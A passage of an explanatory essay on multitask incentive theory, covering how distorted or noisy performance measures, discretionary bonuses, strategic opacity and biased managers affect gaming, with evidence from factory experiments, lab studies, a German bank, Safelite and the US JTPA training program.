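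Setting the incentive rate too low can lose at most the whole gain from incentive pay, but there is no limit to the loss from setting it too high. In AI training, true quality can similarly rise and then fall as a model moves away from the reference policy.

### When is noise the bigger problem?

Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". This follows from his assumption of a risk-neutral agent, who is indifferent to noise. With a risk-averse agent, which matters more depends on the parameter values.

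Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits the surplus into the best attainable amount and two factors, one for distortion and one for noise:

S(b*) = ½|v|² × cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|p|²).

Since cos²θ equals 1/(1 + tan²θ), the two factors have the same form, and noise does more damage than distortion exactly when rσ²/|p|² is greater than tan²θ. For the mechanic's profit measure, tan²θ is 9, so rσ²/|p|² would have to reach 9 for noise to do as much harm. A noiseless measure that misses one of two equally valuable tasks is at 45 degrees, where tan²θ is 1, and loses half the surplus. The aligned measure with rσ² = 2 loses the same amount.

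This common form also explains how Holmstrom and Milgrom could replace noise with manipulation in their footnote. If real effort costs ½e² and manipulation is measured in units that cost the same as real effort, the ease of manipulation k equals tan²θ.

Noise is easier to reduce than distortion, however. Averaging four readings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the aligned measure's share from 50% to 80%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 94%. A measure that responds only to repairs stays at 50% however many readings the shop takes. These gains require the errors to be independent. A recession that lasts all year affects every monthly figure, so averaging the months would not remove its effect.

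Gibbons also suggests that risk aversion may matter less for firms than for individuals. If so, alignment deserves more weight in a supplier's contract than in a mechanic's pay.

### Some tasks are harder than others

The angle is a limited measure of distortion because it predicts the surplus only if every task is equally costly to the agent and no task makes another easier or harder. For example, the earlier test that responds to basic skills but not to reasoning has an angle of 45 degrees however the two tasks interact, but its surplus varies. The test yields 50% of the attainable surplus if the tasks are independent, 25% with the effort substitution assumed earlier (C12 = 0.5), and 75% if the tasks help each other to the same degree (C12 = −0.5).

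Unequal difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose repair work is nine times as hard for the mechanic as advice, so that her effort cost is ½(9a1² + a2²). Noiseless measures of repairs alone and of advice alone are both at 45 degrees to value, but the repair measure now yields 10% of the attainable surplus and the advice measure 90%, because most of what is worth doing is advice. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, makes the general point that the ranking of imperfect measures depends on the agent's abilities even without noise.

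When performance measures are noisy, a distorted one can be better than an aligned one. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, proves that among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, |p|²/σ², an aligned measure is always the best only if all tasks are equally difficult and independent.

Suppose the mechanic could be paid on an aligned measure, (1, 1), or on a measure of advice alone, (0, √2). Each has a noise variance of 2, so both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If she doesn't mind risk, the aligned measure produces a surplus of 0.56 and the advice measure 0.50. But if her risk aversion r is 1, the aligned measure produces 0.20 and the advice measure 0.25.

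Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best measure leans toward easy tasks, even though leaning toward hard ones might stop the agent from neglecting them. A given piece rate produces much more effort on an easy task, so the principal gets more work for the same risk to the agent. The division of effort gets worse, but the reduction in risk outweighs this.

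In Budde's example, only one task creates value, but working on a second task makes the first easier. A measure of the valuable task alone is perfectly aligned. A measure that rewards both tasks equally is 45 degrees out of alignment and has twice the noise variance, yet it gives the higher surplus when r exceeds 2.

Much of Baker's analysis holds despite this objection. Thiele shows that an aligned measure leads the agent to divide her effort in the ideal proportions whatever her costs, and that no other measure does. Without noise or risk aversion, it is therefore still the best measure. Budde shows that the cos² formula also holds if one first redefines the tasks so that they are equally costly and independent. In his example, this raises the distorted measure's share from 50% to 75%. Schnedler restores the advantage of aligned measures by adjusting the signal-to-noise ratio for task costs.

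These repairs make the angle harder to use. An employer can estimate how a job's tasks affect profits and the measure, but to adjust for costs he also needs to know how hard the agent finds each task. Schnedler points out that the agent knows this best and has an incentive to misrepresent it.

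## How do subjective evaluation, uncertainty about the measure and the choice of staff limit gaming?

A firm with a distorted measure has options besides weak incentives. A boss who can see what the pay formula leaves out can judge the work directly. The firm can also keep workers uncertain about which task will pay, or hire people who would do the neglected task anyway.

### A bonus at the boss's discretion

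Subjective evaluation means judging performance without a fixed formula, in a way that a court couldn't check. Lincoln Electric, which makes arc welding equipment, combines it with piece rates. About half of a worker's pay depends on the number of items she makes. The other half is a year-end bonus based on her supervisor's rating of her dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation.

Nobody can enforce such a bonus, so a firm that has promised to reward good work can save money by claiming that the work was poor. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993, published as a journal article in 1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy ask when workers can believe the promise.

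Each year in their model, a worker either makes a contribution worth 1 to the firm or makes none. Her effort a is the probability that she makes it, and it costs her γa². She and her boss can both see whether she succeeded, but neither could prove it in court. A court could check a separate measure, which registers success with probability μa. As in Baker's 1992 model, the worker knows μ, which is how strongly effort will move the measure, before she decides how hard to work. Since μ averages 1, its variance measures the distortion.

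The firm pays the employee a salary, a formula bonus b if the measure registers success, and a discretionary bonus d if the boss judges that she made the contribution. She chooses effort a = (d + μb)/2γ, while the best effort is 1/2γ whatever μ is. A discretionary bonus of 1 and no formula bonus would therefore produce the best effort.

Suppose that there is no formula, and that workers who see the firm break its promise will never work for it again. The firm then pays the bonus only if the future profits it would lose are worth at least as much. If V(d) is its expected yearly profit and i is the interest rate at which it discounts the future, the condition is

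V(d)/i ≥ d.

In one of the paper's examples, γ is 3 and the worker could earn 0.02 elsewhere. The firm can credibly promise the full bonus at an interest rate of 5%, but only 0.89 at 7% and nothing at 10%.

### How a better formula can destroy the bonus

Once a usable formula exists, a firm that breaks its promise may not have to close. Workers who no longer trust the boss might still work for formula pay. The firm therefore honors the discretionary bonus only if using both bonuses earns it at least i·d more each year than the formula alone. The largest credible bonus is

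d = 2 − 4γi(1 + var μ)/var μ,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. It falls as the measure improves, because a firm with a good formula loses little by cheating.

The effect is the opposite if the measure is so distorted that the firm could not make a profit with the formula alone. The firm would still have to close if it failed to pay a promised bonus. A better measure then increases the profits it would lose by closing, so it can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus.

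The table works through the same example at an interest rate of 8%. The measure improves from one row to the next.

| Variance of μ | Discretionary bonus | Formula bonus | Share of attainable surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No measure | 0.69 | none | 91% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

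The formula becomes profitable by itself when the variance falls below about 3.2, and the discretionary bonus shrinks as the variance falls further. The firm and the worker are much worse off with a variance of 1 than with a variance of 3, even though the measure is better. Both would gain if the firm could commit to never relying on the formula alone.

The two bonuses can also depend on each other. At an interest rate of 9% and a variance of 4, the firm could not operate with either bonus alone, but it could with a discretionary bonus of 0.56 and a formula bonus of 0.09 together.

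The destructive effect depends on workers accepting formula pay from a firm that has cheated them. Baker and colleagues point out that workers may refuse, because formula pay also requires trust. A firm can cut the piece rate once its workers show how fast they can work. If a firm that cheated always had to close, a better measure would never weaken the discretionary bonus.

Lincoln Electric's bonuses come to roughly twice its net income after tax, so the firm has a lot to gain by not paying them. According to the paper, piece rates make the workforce so productive that the firm would lose even more by withholding the bonuses. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the case was chosen to illustrate it.

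A boss can also use discretion to correct the bonus formula. If she can tell afterwards how easy the numbers were to get (μ), she can pay 1/μ for a measured success, which removes the distortion. The bonus is then largest when hard work barely raised the measure, which is also when the firm is most tempted not to pay.

### Faults in the ratings

The firm in this model is tempted to rate too harshly, because it keeps the money it doesn't pay out. A supervisor who spends the firm's money and has to work beside the people she rates may be tempted to rate too kindly. Leniency that adds the same amount to every rating does little harm, since the firm can offset it with a lower salary. Compressing the ratings is worse, because it weakens the incentive. If ratings differ by only half as much as performance does, a bonus based on them gives workers half the intended reason to do better.

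Favoritism weakens incentives because a worker who expects the supervisor's friends to get the bonus has less reason to work for it. Workers can also game the rater. Baker and colleagues model this with a rating that registers success with probability εa, where a is the worker's effort and only she knows ε. She works hard when the supervisor is likely to be impressed, whether or not the work is valuable, so a biased rating distorts effort in the same way as a bad measure.

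If the firm can credibly promise the bonus, such a rating yields 1/(1 + var ε) of the attainable surplus. With a variance of 1, this share is half. Averaging the ratings of two supervisors with unrelated quirks raises it to 67%, and averaging four raises it to 80%. The gain disappears if all four have the same prejudice. Universities apply this idea by leaving tenure decisions to a committee, and they can make gaming even harder by keeping the members' names secret.

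The paper argues for these effects but doesn't measure how common they are. One of its cases is a composite law firm that a consultant assembled from typical problems at professional partnerships. While the firm was small, its three founders divided the profits as they saw fit, and they could usually persuade unhappy partners that the decision was reasonable. As the firm grew, a committee that knew less about each partner's work took over. Partners complained, and the committee began to consult billable hours, fees collected and similar data. It didn't publish the weight it gave each measure because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula.

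### Keeping the agent guessing

Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument in 1830, when he wanted civil service candidates not to know which parts of the syllabus the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

Their agent has two tasks and finds one easier, but the principal doesn't know which. If E is her effort on the easier task and H her effort on the harder one, her cost is ½(E + λH)², with λ at least 1. As with the home contractor, she can move effort freely between tasks, but here an extra unit of effort on the harder task adds λ times as much to her cost. The principal wants her to balance the two tasks. When H is the smaller effort, the work is worth (δH + E)/(δ + 1), where a larger δ means that the neglected task matters more. Each task has its own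 measure, with noise of variance σ².

If the principal announces equal pay rates for the two tasks, the agent spends all her effort on the easier one. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would make her willing to do both, but the principal would have to know which task she finds harder. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks. An agent who finds task 1 easier would choose the contract meant for the other type, which pays extra for task 1, and work only on that task.

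Now suppose the principal commits to tossing a coin after the agent has done the work. The toss determines which task earns the rate b, and the other earns sb, where s is less than 1. An agent who has favored the easier task will earn more if that task gets the higher rate. The difference between her two possible incomes is b(1 − s)(E − H). Because she dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth M = exp[rb(1 − s)(E − H)] times as much to her after the unlucky toss as after the lucky one, where r is her risk aversion.

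More effort on the harder task pays best after exactly that toss, so it works like insurance. She does some of both tasks only if the value of effort on the harder task, relative to the easier one, matches its relative cost:

(s + M)/(1 + sM) = λ.

Solving for the gap between her efforts gives

E − H = ln[(λ − s)/(1 − sλ)] / [rb(1 − s)].

This requires s to be less than 1/λ. The gap shrinks when she is more averse to risk, pay is stronger, or the two tasks are closer in difficulty. An agent who doesn't mind risk has M = 1 and ignores the harder task as before.

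The table uses λ = 1.2, r = 4 and σ² = 0.02, with unrelated noise in the two measures. The value of b is adjusted so that E + λH stays the same.

| Rate on the other task, as a share of b (s) | b | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Cost of risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| −0.5 | 1.56 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.122 |

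In the last row, good results on the less favored task reduce her pay. That makes her efforts on the two tasks almost equal, but the principal has to pay her a risk premium of about three quarters of the value of what the work produces. Most of this risk comes from noise in the measures, because the scheme concentrates her pay on one noisy measure instead of spreading it over two. The coin toss adds little risk once she has balanced her efforts.

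The middle row is close to the best choice if δ = 3. It gives the principal about 70% of what he could get if he knew which task the agent found easier, compared with about half under the best announced menu.

An announced scheme is better if the principal knows which task is easier, or if the agent doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both. It is also better if δ is no greater than λ, since balance is then not worth its cost, and if the tasks are equally hard and their errors less than perfectly correlated. Provided that balance matters enough to the principal, Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy wins in three limiting cases:

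- The agent's preference between the tasks is very slight.
- She is extremely averse to risk and the measures are very precise.
- The noise is close to zero, or the errors in the two measures are almost perfectly correlated.

In each of them, the principal earns nearly as much as if he knew her preference.

These results apply only when pay is linear after the coin toss. If the principal could write any contract, some announced formula would give the same incentives at a lower cost, although it might be too complicated for the agent to understand. The paper's defense of the restriction is reasonable for people, who respond poorly to complicated pay schemes. It is less clear whether AI training has any equivalent of an agent insuring herself against a coin toss.

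Instead of tossing a coin, the principal can wait for the results and then choose which of the two formulas to apply. The more the agent neglects a task, the more likely he is to choose the formula that rewards it, because her pay will be lower under that formula. Choosing afterward balances her efforts better than the coin toss and puts less risk on her.

### Hiring someone with a bias

A firm that relies on secrecy or discretion takes the agent's preferences as given. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) let the firm choose a manager based on preferences, and conclude that it should often hire one who cares more than the firm does about whatever the firm measures badly. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) develops the same model and calculates what the firm gains.

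A chief executive divides a fixed budget, spending a share a on social impact and 1 − a on profit. She knows how much spending on each will raise its true output and its measured output, but the firm doesn't. The correlation between the effect on true output and the effect on measured output is ρ1 for impact and ρ2 for profit. She earns a salary plus a rate b1 on measured impact and b2 on measured profit, and she is risk-neutral.

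The firm has a preferred share a0 and loses ½k(a − a0)² when she departs from it. The manager prefers a0 + Δ, where Δ is her bias toward impact, and loses ½c(a − a0 − Δ)² when she departs from that. If p1 and p2 are the effects of spending on the two measures, she chooses

a = a0 + Δ + (b1p1 − b2p2)/c.

The firm wants b2, the manager's pay for profit, to be high so that she acts on what she knows about profitable opportunities. But a high b2 also reduces average spending on impact, including when impact is the better use of the money. The firm can't correct this by raising b1, her pay for impact ratings, because she would then spend on whatever improves the ratings. It therefore has to limit b2 if the manager is unbiased, but can raise it if she leans toward impact, because her preference offsets the effect of profit pay.

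If all the effects vary equally, with a standard deviation of 1, the best rates are

b1 = c(2ρ1 + ρ2 − kΔ) / 3(c + k) and b2 = c(ρ1 + 2ρ2 + kΔ) / 3(c + k),

and the best bias is

Δ = (ρ2 − ρ1) / (3c + k).

Suppose that c = k = 1, and that the correlation is 0.9 for profit and 0.3 for impact.

| Manager | Bias (Δ) | Rate on impact | Rate on profit | Average share for impact, relative to a0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
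| Unbiased | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Best for the firm | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0 |

The biased manager's preferences and her pay cancel out on average, so impact gets the share the firm prefers, and she still responds to what she learns. The benefit is small in this example. Incentive pay for an unbiased manager adds 0.195 to the surplus, and choosing a manager with the best bias adds another 0.0075, about 4% as much.

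If the effects vary by different amounts, the firm should choose a manager biased toward impact exactly when ρ2σv2/σp2 is greater than ρ1σv1/σp1, where σv is the standard deviation of the effect on true output and σp is that of the effect on the measure. An unbiased manager is best if she has no private information about output, or none about how spending affects one of the measures. She is also best if the measures are unrelated to output, if they capture it perfectly, or if the firm measures both dimensions equally well.

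Holmstrom and Milgrom would deal with such a conflict by giving the two tasks to different people. That isn't possible here, because dividing the budget is a single decision. The model also assumes that the firm can recognize a candidate's bias, which is harder when candidates know what the firm is looking for.

Chaigneau and colleagues use the model to defend companies that announce a social purpose and then tie executives' pay almost entirely to the share price. Critics call this greenwashing, but a sincere firm would do the same if it had hired a manager who cared about impact. Pay data alone therefore can't distinguish sincere firms from insincere ones. That would require evidence about the managers' own preferences, such as their donations or voting records.

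Even then, comparing managers across firms could mislead. Firms that measure impact worst gain most from biased managers and will outbid others for them, but bad measurement also leads these firms to offer weaker incentives for both profit and impact. If measurement quality and managers' preferences are each spread evenly over a range, more biased managers get stronger incentives for profit only when k is greater than the range of measurement quality divided by the range of preferences. Otherwise they get weaker incentives for both profit and impact, even though each firm follows the rule of giving a more biased manager stronger incentives for profit.

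## Do workers and firms behave as the multitask model predicts?

The multitask model predicts that workers who earn more for a measured task will neglect unmeasured tasks that compete with it. It also predicts that employers will foresee this and keep incentives weak wherever the neglected work matters. The prediction about workers is hard to test because the researcher has to measure the work that the employer can't.

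### Faster work and more defects

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues solved this problem with secret inspectors. They studied 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who packed clocks and alarm devices or did simple assembly. The factories counted each worker's output but checked at most 5% of it for quality, and they didn't record who had made faulty items. Out of the workers' sight, the inspectors checked every unit and traced each defect to the worker who made it. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

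After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The table compares the same workers' results with the bonus and with the encouraging letter.

| Workers' usual pay | Effect of the bonus on output | Effect on the defect rate |
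| --- | --- | --- |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No significant change |

The percentage increases in defects are large partly because defects were rare. With the encouraging letter, workers made on average 1.2% of the errors they could have made. With the bonus, they made 1.6%, an increase of a third. The 72% figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which magnifies changes near zero, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects. Hong and colleagues report that other ways of handling the zeros give similar results, and that the raw defect rate changes in the same direction. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its percentage size.

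If each unit could have at most one defect, a group that made 1,000 units with 12 defects under the encouraging letter would make about 1,162 units with 19 defects under the bonus. The 7 extra defects would outweigh the 162 extra units only if a defect cost more than 20 times what a unit was worth. But the bonus also added about 40% to base pay for 16% more output, so the factories could have lost money on it even with perfect quality. Hong and colleagues didn't study whether the bonus was profitable.

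The encouraging letter raised output by 9% over the baseline, with no increase in defects according to the regressions. So the workers could speed up somewhat without lowering quality, and the loss of quality came from the bonus.

The version that Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) published under the same title also finds a significant trade-off only among workers on hourly wages. They attribute this to piece-rate workers already being close to their maximum speed. Piece rates may still harm quality, since workers who had been on them all along may have become less careful long before the experiment began. The experiment can't show whether they had, because the piece-rate factories gave their workers different tasks.

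### Choosing between a piece rate and a voluntary bonus

*Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2004) tested both predictions in a laboratory in Munich. Students played employers and employees for ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. The employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer earned 10 tokens times the product of the two efforts. Twelve units of effort cost the employee 70 tokens however she divided them. They were worth 360 tokens to the employer if the employee split them evenly and 200 if she put 10 into one task and 2 into the other.

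Both players saw both efforts, but a contract could pay only for effort on task 1. The employer could offer a wage plus a piece rate for that task, or a wage plus a bonus that he was free not to pay. If everyone were selfish, no employer would pay the bonus and no employee would work for it, so the piece rate would be the better contract.

| | Piece rate | Voluntary bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts offered | 63 | 267 |
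| Average effort on task 1 | 8.95 | About 6 |
| Average effort on task 2 | 2.75 | About 6 |
| Employer's average profit, in tokens | 67 | 237 |

Total effort was almost the same under both contracts, so nearly all the difference in profit came from how employees divided it between the tasks. Employees also earned more under the bonus. Of the 56 piece-rate employees, 26 chose the minimum effort on task 2, so Fehr and Schmidt overstate the result when they write that almost all of them ignored it. Average effort on task 2 did fall to the minimum by the last two rounds.

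The bonus had mixed results. A quarter of the employees who accepted it did as little as possible on both tasks, while a third chose effort levels of 9 or 10 on both. Of the 175 employees whose efforts added up to at least 10, 45 got no bonus. But employees who gave the maximum effort received more than 250 tokens on average, and that effort cost them 150. Employers paid less when the two efforts were unequal.

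In the model by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, a firm pays the discretionary bonus it promised because breaking the promise would reduce its future profits. The employers in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment had no future dealings with their employees and often paid the bonus anyway. Fehr and Schmidt attribute this to a dislike of unequal earnings, which only some people have. Their design favored subjective evaluation, however, because the employer could see the effort on task 2 perfectly and at no cost. It also ruled out combining a piece rate with a bonus, as Lincoln Electric does.

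### When managers can't see everything

Managers in real firms have to find out what their staff have done. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) studied a German retail bank with more than 250 branches. A branch that met its profit target received a bonus pool, which its manager divided among the staff according to her own judgment. The bank randomly chose 23 branches from groups of similar ones. In July 2003, it gave their managers a figure for the profit each employee had brought in and told them to use these figures to set targets and divide the pool.

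Over the next six months, total profit in the 23 branches rose by about 2% relative to the others. Profits on loans, which made up more than 90% of the total, barely changed on average. Profits on investment products rose by 18% and those on savings plans by 42%, although much of that last increase came after a draft law to abolish a subsidy for new plans had boosted demand. Manthei and Sliwka's explanation is that a busy manager watches the product that matters most to profits, so her evaluations give employees little reason to sell the minor ones. Subjective evaluation can therefore also lead employees to neglect some tasks.

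In branches with the equivalent of six or fewer full-time employees, every employee sold every product. Their profits on investment products rose by about 28%, but their profits on loans fell by 2.75%. Loans were normally worth about 16 times as much to the bank as investment products, so the loss on loans was enough to cancel the gain, and total profit in these branches didn't change significantly. Larger branches, where employees could specialize, had no such fall in loan profits. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for giving competing tasks to different people.

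The employees also seem to have gamed the starting date. They learned of the new system two months ahead and immediately began arranging about 11% more customer appointments, but profits rose significantly only once the bank started measuring them for each employee. Manthei and Sliwka infer that staff delayed sales until they would count.

Only 23 branches were in the new system, so the estimates are imprecise, especially for savings plans and credit cards. The bank measured outcomes by appointments and profits, so the experiment can't show whether employees sold customers products that suited them.

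### Do employers choose the contracts the model recommends?

Most evidence on employers comes from comparing the contracts that different firms already use. Anderson and Schmittlein (1984), in *Integration of the Sales Force*, studied the electronic components industry, where a manufacturer can employ its own sales staff or sell through independent agents. Manufacturers were more likely to employ their own staff when performance was hard to evaluate, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employment later predicted. They were also more likely to do so when the work required assets specific to the relationship, as Williamson's theory predicts, but two other predictions of his theory failed.

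The link between weak incentives and hard-to-evaluate performance isn't strong evidence for the multitask model in particular, because the one-task theory, which is based on risk, also implies that incentives should be weak when measures are noisy. Telling the two theories apart requires evidence about the other tasks in the job.

Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies that come closer to this. Brown (1990) found that incentive pay is less common in jobs with a variety of duties, and MacLeod and Parent (1999) found that workers on piece rates or commission tend to have fewer tasks and more autonomy. Both patterns fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's account. But output may also be harder to measure in a varied job, so risk could still be part of the explanation.

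Comparing franchisees with the salaried managers of company-owned outlets avoids this difficulty. In a restaurant chain, for example, luck affects sales about equally at both kinds of outlet. The franchisee, like the driver who owns her van, has a reason not to boost this month's sales by neglecting the building or the customers. But the comparison shows only a correlation. The chain decides which outlets to franchise, and people who put their savings into a restaurant probably differ from those who apply to manage one. We can't tell from either group's results what would happen if the chain put its salaried managers on commission.

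The factories in Fujian give reason to doubt that employers match pay to each task so carefully. According to Hong and colleagues, the factories usually chose hourly wages if their main products came from teams or assembly lines, and piece rates if individuals made the products and demand was steady. Each factory then paid nearly all its production workers the same way. As a result, two of the five factories paid piece rates for tasks whose quality they hardly checked, which is unwise under the multitask model if quality matters much.

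### What Safelite gained from piece rates

Weak incentives can also be expensive. Safelite Glass, an American company that installs car windows, paid its installers by the hour until new managers gradually moved them to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. The company still guaranteed installers roughly their old wage. The economist Edward Lazear used the company's records to estimate that output rose by between 20% and 36%, depending on what he held constant (Lazear 1996, *Performance Pay and Productivity*). The published version, Lazear (2000), reports a 44% increase in output per worker and a rise in profits.

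More than half of the gain in the 1996 paper came from the average installer producing more. The rest came from selection, because the most productive installers became less likely to leave and the company could hire better ones. MIT Sloan's teaching slides, *Safelight Autoglass*, divide a gain of 40% equally between the two causes. A fixed wage may protect quality and still drive away the people who would have done the most work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model leaves out this drawback because it takes the agent as given, and the Chinese experiment couldn't detect it because it compared the same workers over a few days.

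The installers didn't rush and do bad work, because, as Hong and colleagues note, they had to reinstall defective windshields at their own cost. Living Economics, an educational website, adds that faults were easy to detect and that a computer system traced each job to its installer. The company was in effect paying for windshields that stayed in place, so little of the quality it cared about went unmeasured.

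Under the multitask model, such a job should have strong incentives, so Safelite's old hourly wage is puzzling. In 1996 Lazear wrote that firms that keep hourly wages must find that benefits such as cheaper monitoring, and perhaps better quality, outweigh the lost output. By 2000 he had concluded that Safelite had apparently chosen the wrong system. If he was right, a firm's use of weak incentives isn't enough to show that they are best for it.

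Safelite is one company, and companies that expect to gain from piece rates are more likely to adopt them. In American shoe manufacturing, Freeman and Kleiner found that management policies associated with piece rates can raise productivity but lower profits. They think this fits the broad decline of piece rates in advanced economies. They studied a group of policies that often go together, so piece rates may not be the only cause of the lower profits.

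### When does quality hold up?

In the laboratory, employees on a piece rate put less than half as much effort into the unpaid task as those who hoped for a bonus. The losses in the field were much smaller. Defects in Fujian rose by four per thousand opportunities, and the bank's small branches lost 2.75% of their loan profits. Many other field studies find no loss. Hong and colleagues call the earlier evidence mixed and the trade-offs in it weak.

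Their explanation is that workers in most of those studies knew somebody could see the unrewarded part of their work. Hossain and List had run a similar experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found that quality did not fall. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

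Observation probably works because people care what an editor or manager thinks of them, or expect to deal with her again. Workers may also draw conclusions from the pay scheme. In an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, piece-rate workers did better work than those on a flat wage. The proposed reason, as Manthei and Sliwka describe it, is that workers can take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that the employer can check on them.

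Some results are less settled than they appear in summaries. Englmaier, Roider and Sunde made the piece rate more prominent to harvest workers, who then picked more. Hong and colleagues, citing a 2014 version of the study, report no significant effect on quality, while Manthei and Sliwka, citing a 2016 version, report that quality fell.

The average result also depends on which workplaces researchers study. Employers have good reason to use piece rates mainly where they can catch bad work, as Safelite could, and studies often look at employers who use them. The small losses in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an employer introduced strong incentives where nobody checks the rest of the job.

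## What happened when job-training centers were paid by results?

Paying for unemployed people's job training by results is hard, because nobody can tell when a course ends how much it will add to a trainee's earnings. The US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) still tied part of each local training center's budget to its results from the 1980s until 2000, when a new program replaced the JTPA. The JTPA is one of the best-documented cases of gaming, because researchers have both the centers' records and a randomized trial of the training.

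### How the program paid for results

The program offered classroom courses, subsidized on-the-job training and help finding work, mainly to people on low incomes. The federal government gave the money to the states, and more than 600 local centers decided whom to serve and how. They had a lot of choice because the money covered less than 3% of eligible people, according to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book of studies on the program.

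Congress wanted the program to raise participants' employment and earnings, so the value of training is the difference between what a trainee earns and what she would have earned without it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in an article also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, explain why the government didn't reward centers for this gain. Nobody observes what a trainee would have earned otherwise, and estimating it takes a comparison group and years of data. The Department of Labor instead used results that centers could report quickly. In the late 1980s, the measures for adults included the share of trainees employed on the day they left the program, the average wage of those with jobs, the cost per job, and employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks after they left.

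Each measure had a minimum standard, adjusted for the local economy and the kinds of people the center served. The states wrote the rules for turning results into awards, and a center usually had to meet all the standards, or a specified set of them, to get anything. Courty and Marschke (2011) report in *The JTPA Incentive System* that awards in 1987 averaged 7% of a center's budget, although the largest was 57%.

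Centers had to spend at least 70% of an award on training. They could spend the rest on staff pay, but Courty and Marschke found little evidence of large bonuses. They suggest that managers wanted awards for the bigger budgets and professional recognition, and because local politicians liked to boast about them. The incentive was therefore weak for any one employee but could matter a good deal to a center.

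Even a center that cared only about its trainees could have a reason to game the measures. Heckman and colleagues show this with a model in which this year's award pays for next year's training. Suppose a tactic costs this year's trainees $50,000 in future earnings but wins the center an award that adds $100,000 to the earnings of next year's trainees. The center's trainees gain overall, but the program as a whole may not, because the state funded the award from its training budget and could have spent the money elsewhere.

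### Choosing when a trainee leaves

After a trainee finished her course, the center had up to 90 days to report that she had left the program, and her result counted only once the center reported it. A center therefore did best by reporting trainees with jobs at once and waiting to report the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examined whether centers did this, and the same authors summarize the results in a chapter of the 2011 book. If centers had reported everyone on the last day of training, the employment rate would have been 47.0%. Their choice of dates raised it to 58.3%, so about a fifth of the reported rate was due to timing.

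Centers had another decision to make when the program year ended on June 30. Suppose the standard is 60% and a center has reported 200 departures so far. It also has 30 trainees who have finished their courses but have no job.

| Departures with a job so far | Rate so far | Jobless trainees to report now | Final rate | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 70% | 30 | 61% | Yes |
| 126 | 63% | 10 | 60% | Yes |
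| 110 | 55% | 30 | 48% | No |

The center in the first row can report all 30 and still meet the standard. The center in the middle row can report only 10 before its rate falls to the standard, so it holds the other 20 over to the next year. The center in the last row has already missed its award, so it reports everyone, which gives it a better start on the next award.

Real centers behaved much like this. Centers far above or far below the standard were quicker to report jobless trainees who finished in the last three months of the year. This is good evidence of gaming, because an innocent reason for delay, such as a caseworker still helping someone find a job, would not produce that pattern. Centers also seem to have timed departures to suit the wage measure. Among trainees who changed employers during the 90 days, those whose pay fell were more likely to have left the program, on paper,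 while they still had the better-paid job.

Courty and Marschke found signs that the manipulation did real harm. Training raised earnings by less at the centers that manipulated dates more. Centers were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less from it. Courty and Marschke suggest that the manipulation took up time that staff would otherwise have spent on training. Subtracting 11 points from each rate would have fully corrected for the manipulation only if staff had done nothing more than change dates on forms, and every center had done so equally.

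Bad management could also explain the differences between centers, since a badly run center might both manipulate more and train people worse. The June results are harder to explain this way, although people who train in early summer may differ from those who train at other times.

### A general test for gaming

Courty and Marschke could detect these tactics because they knew the reporting rules. They also devised a test that doesn't require knowing how people game a measure. In *A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), they infer gaming if the measure's correlation with true value falls once the measure starts to count toward rewards.

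For example, suppose that centers differ in how much they raise trainees' earnings, and that these differences and luck contribute equally to the variance in the employment rate 13 weeks after departure. The correlation between the rate and the earnings gains is then 0.71. If the government starts to reward the rate, and differences in how much centers game it add twice as much variance as luck does, the correlation falls to 0.50.

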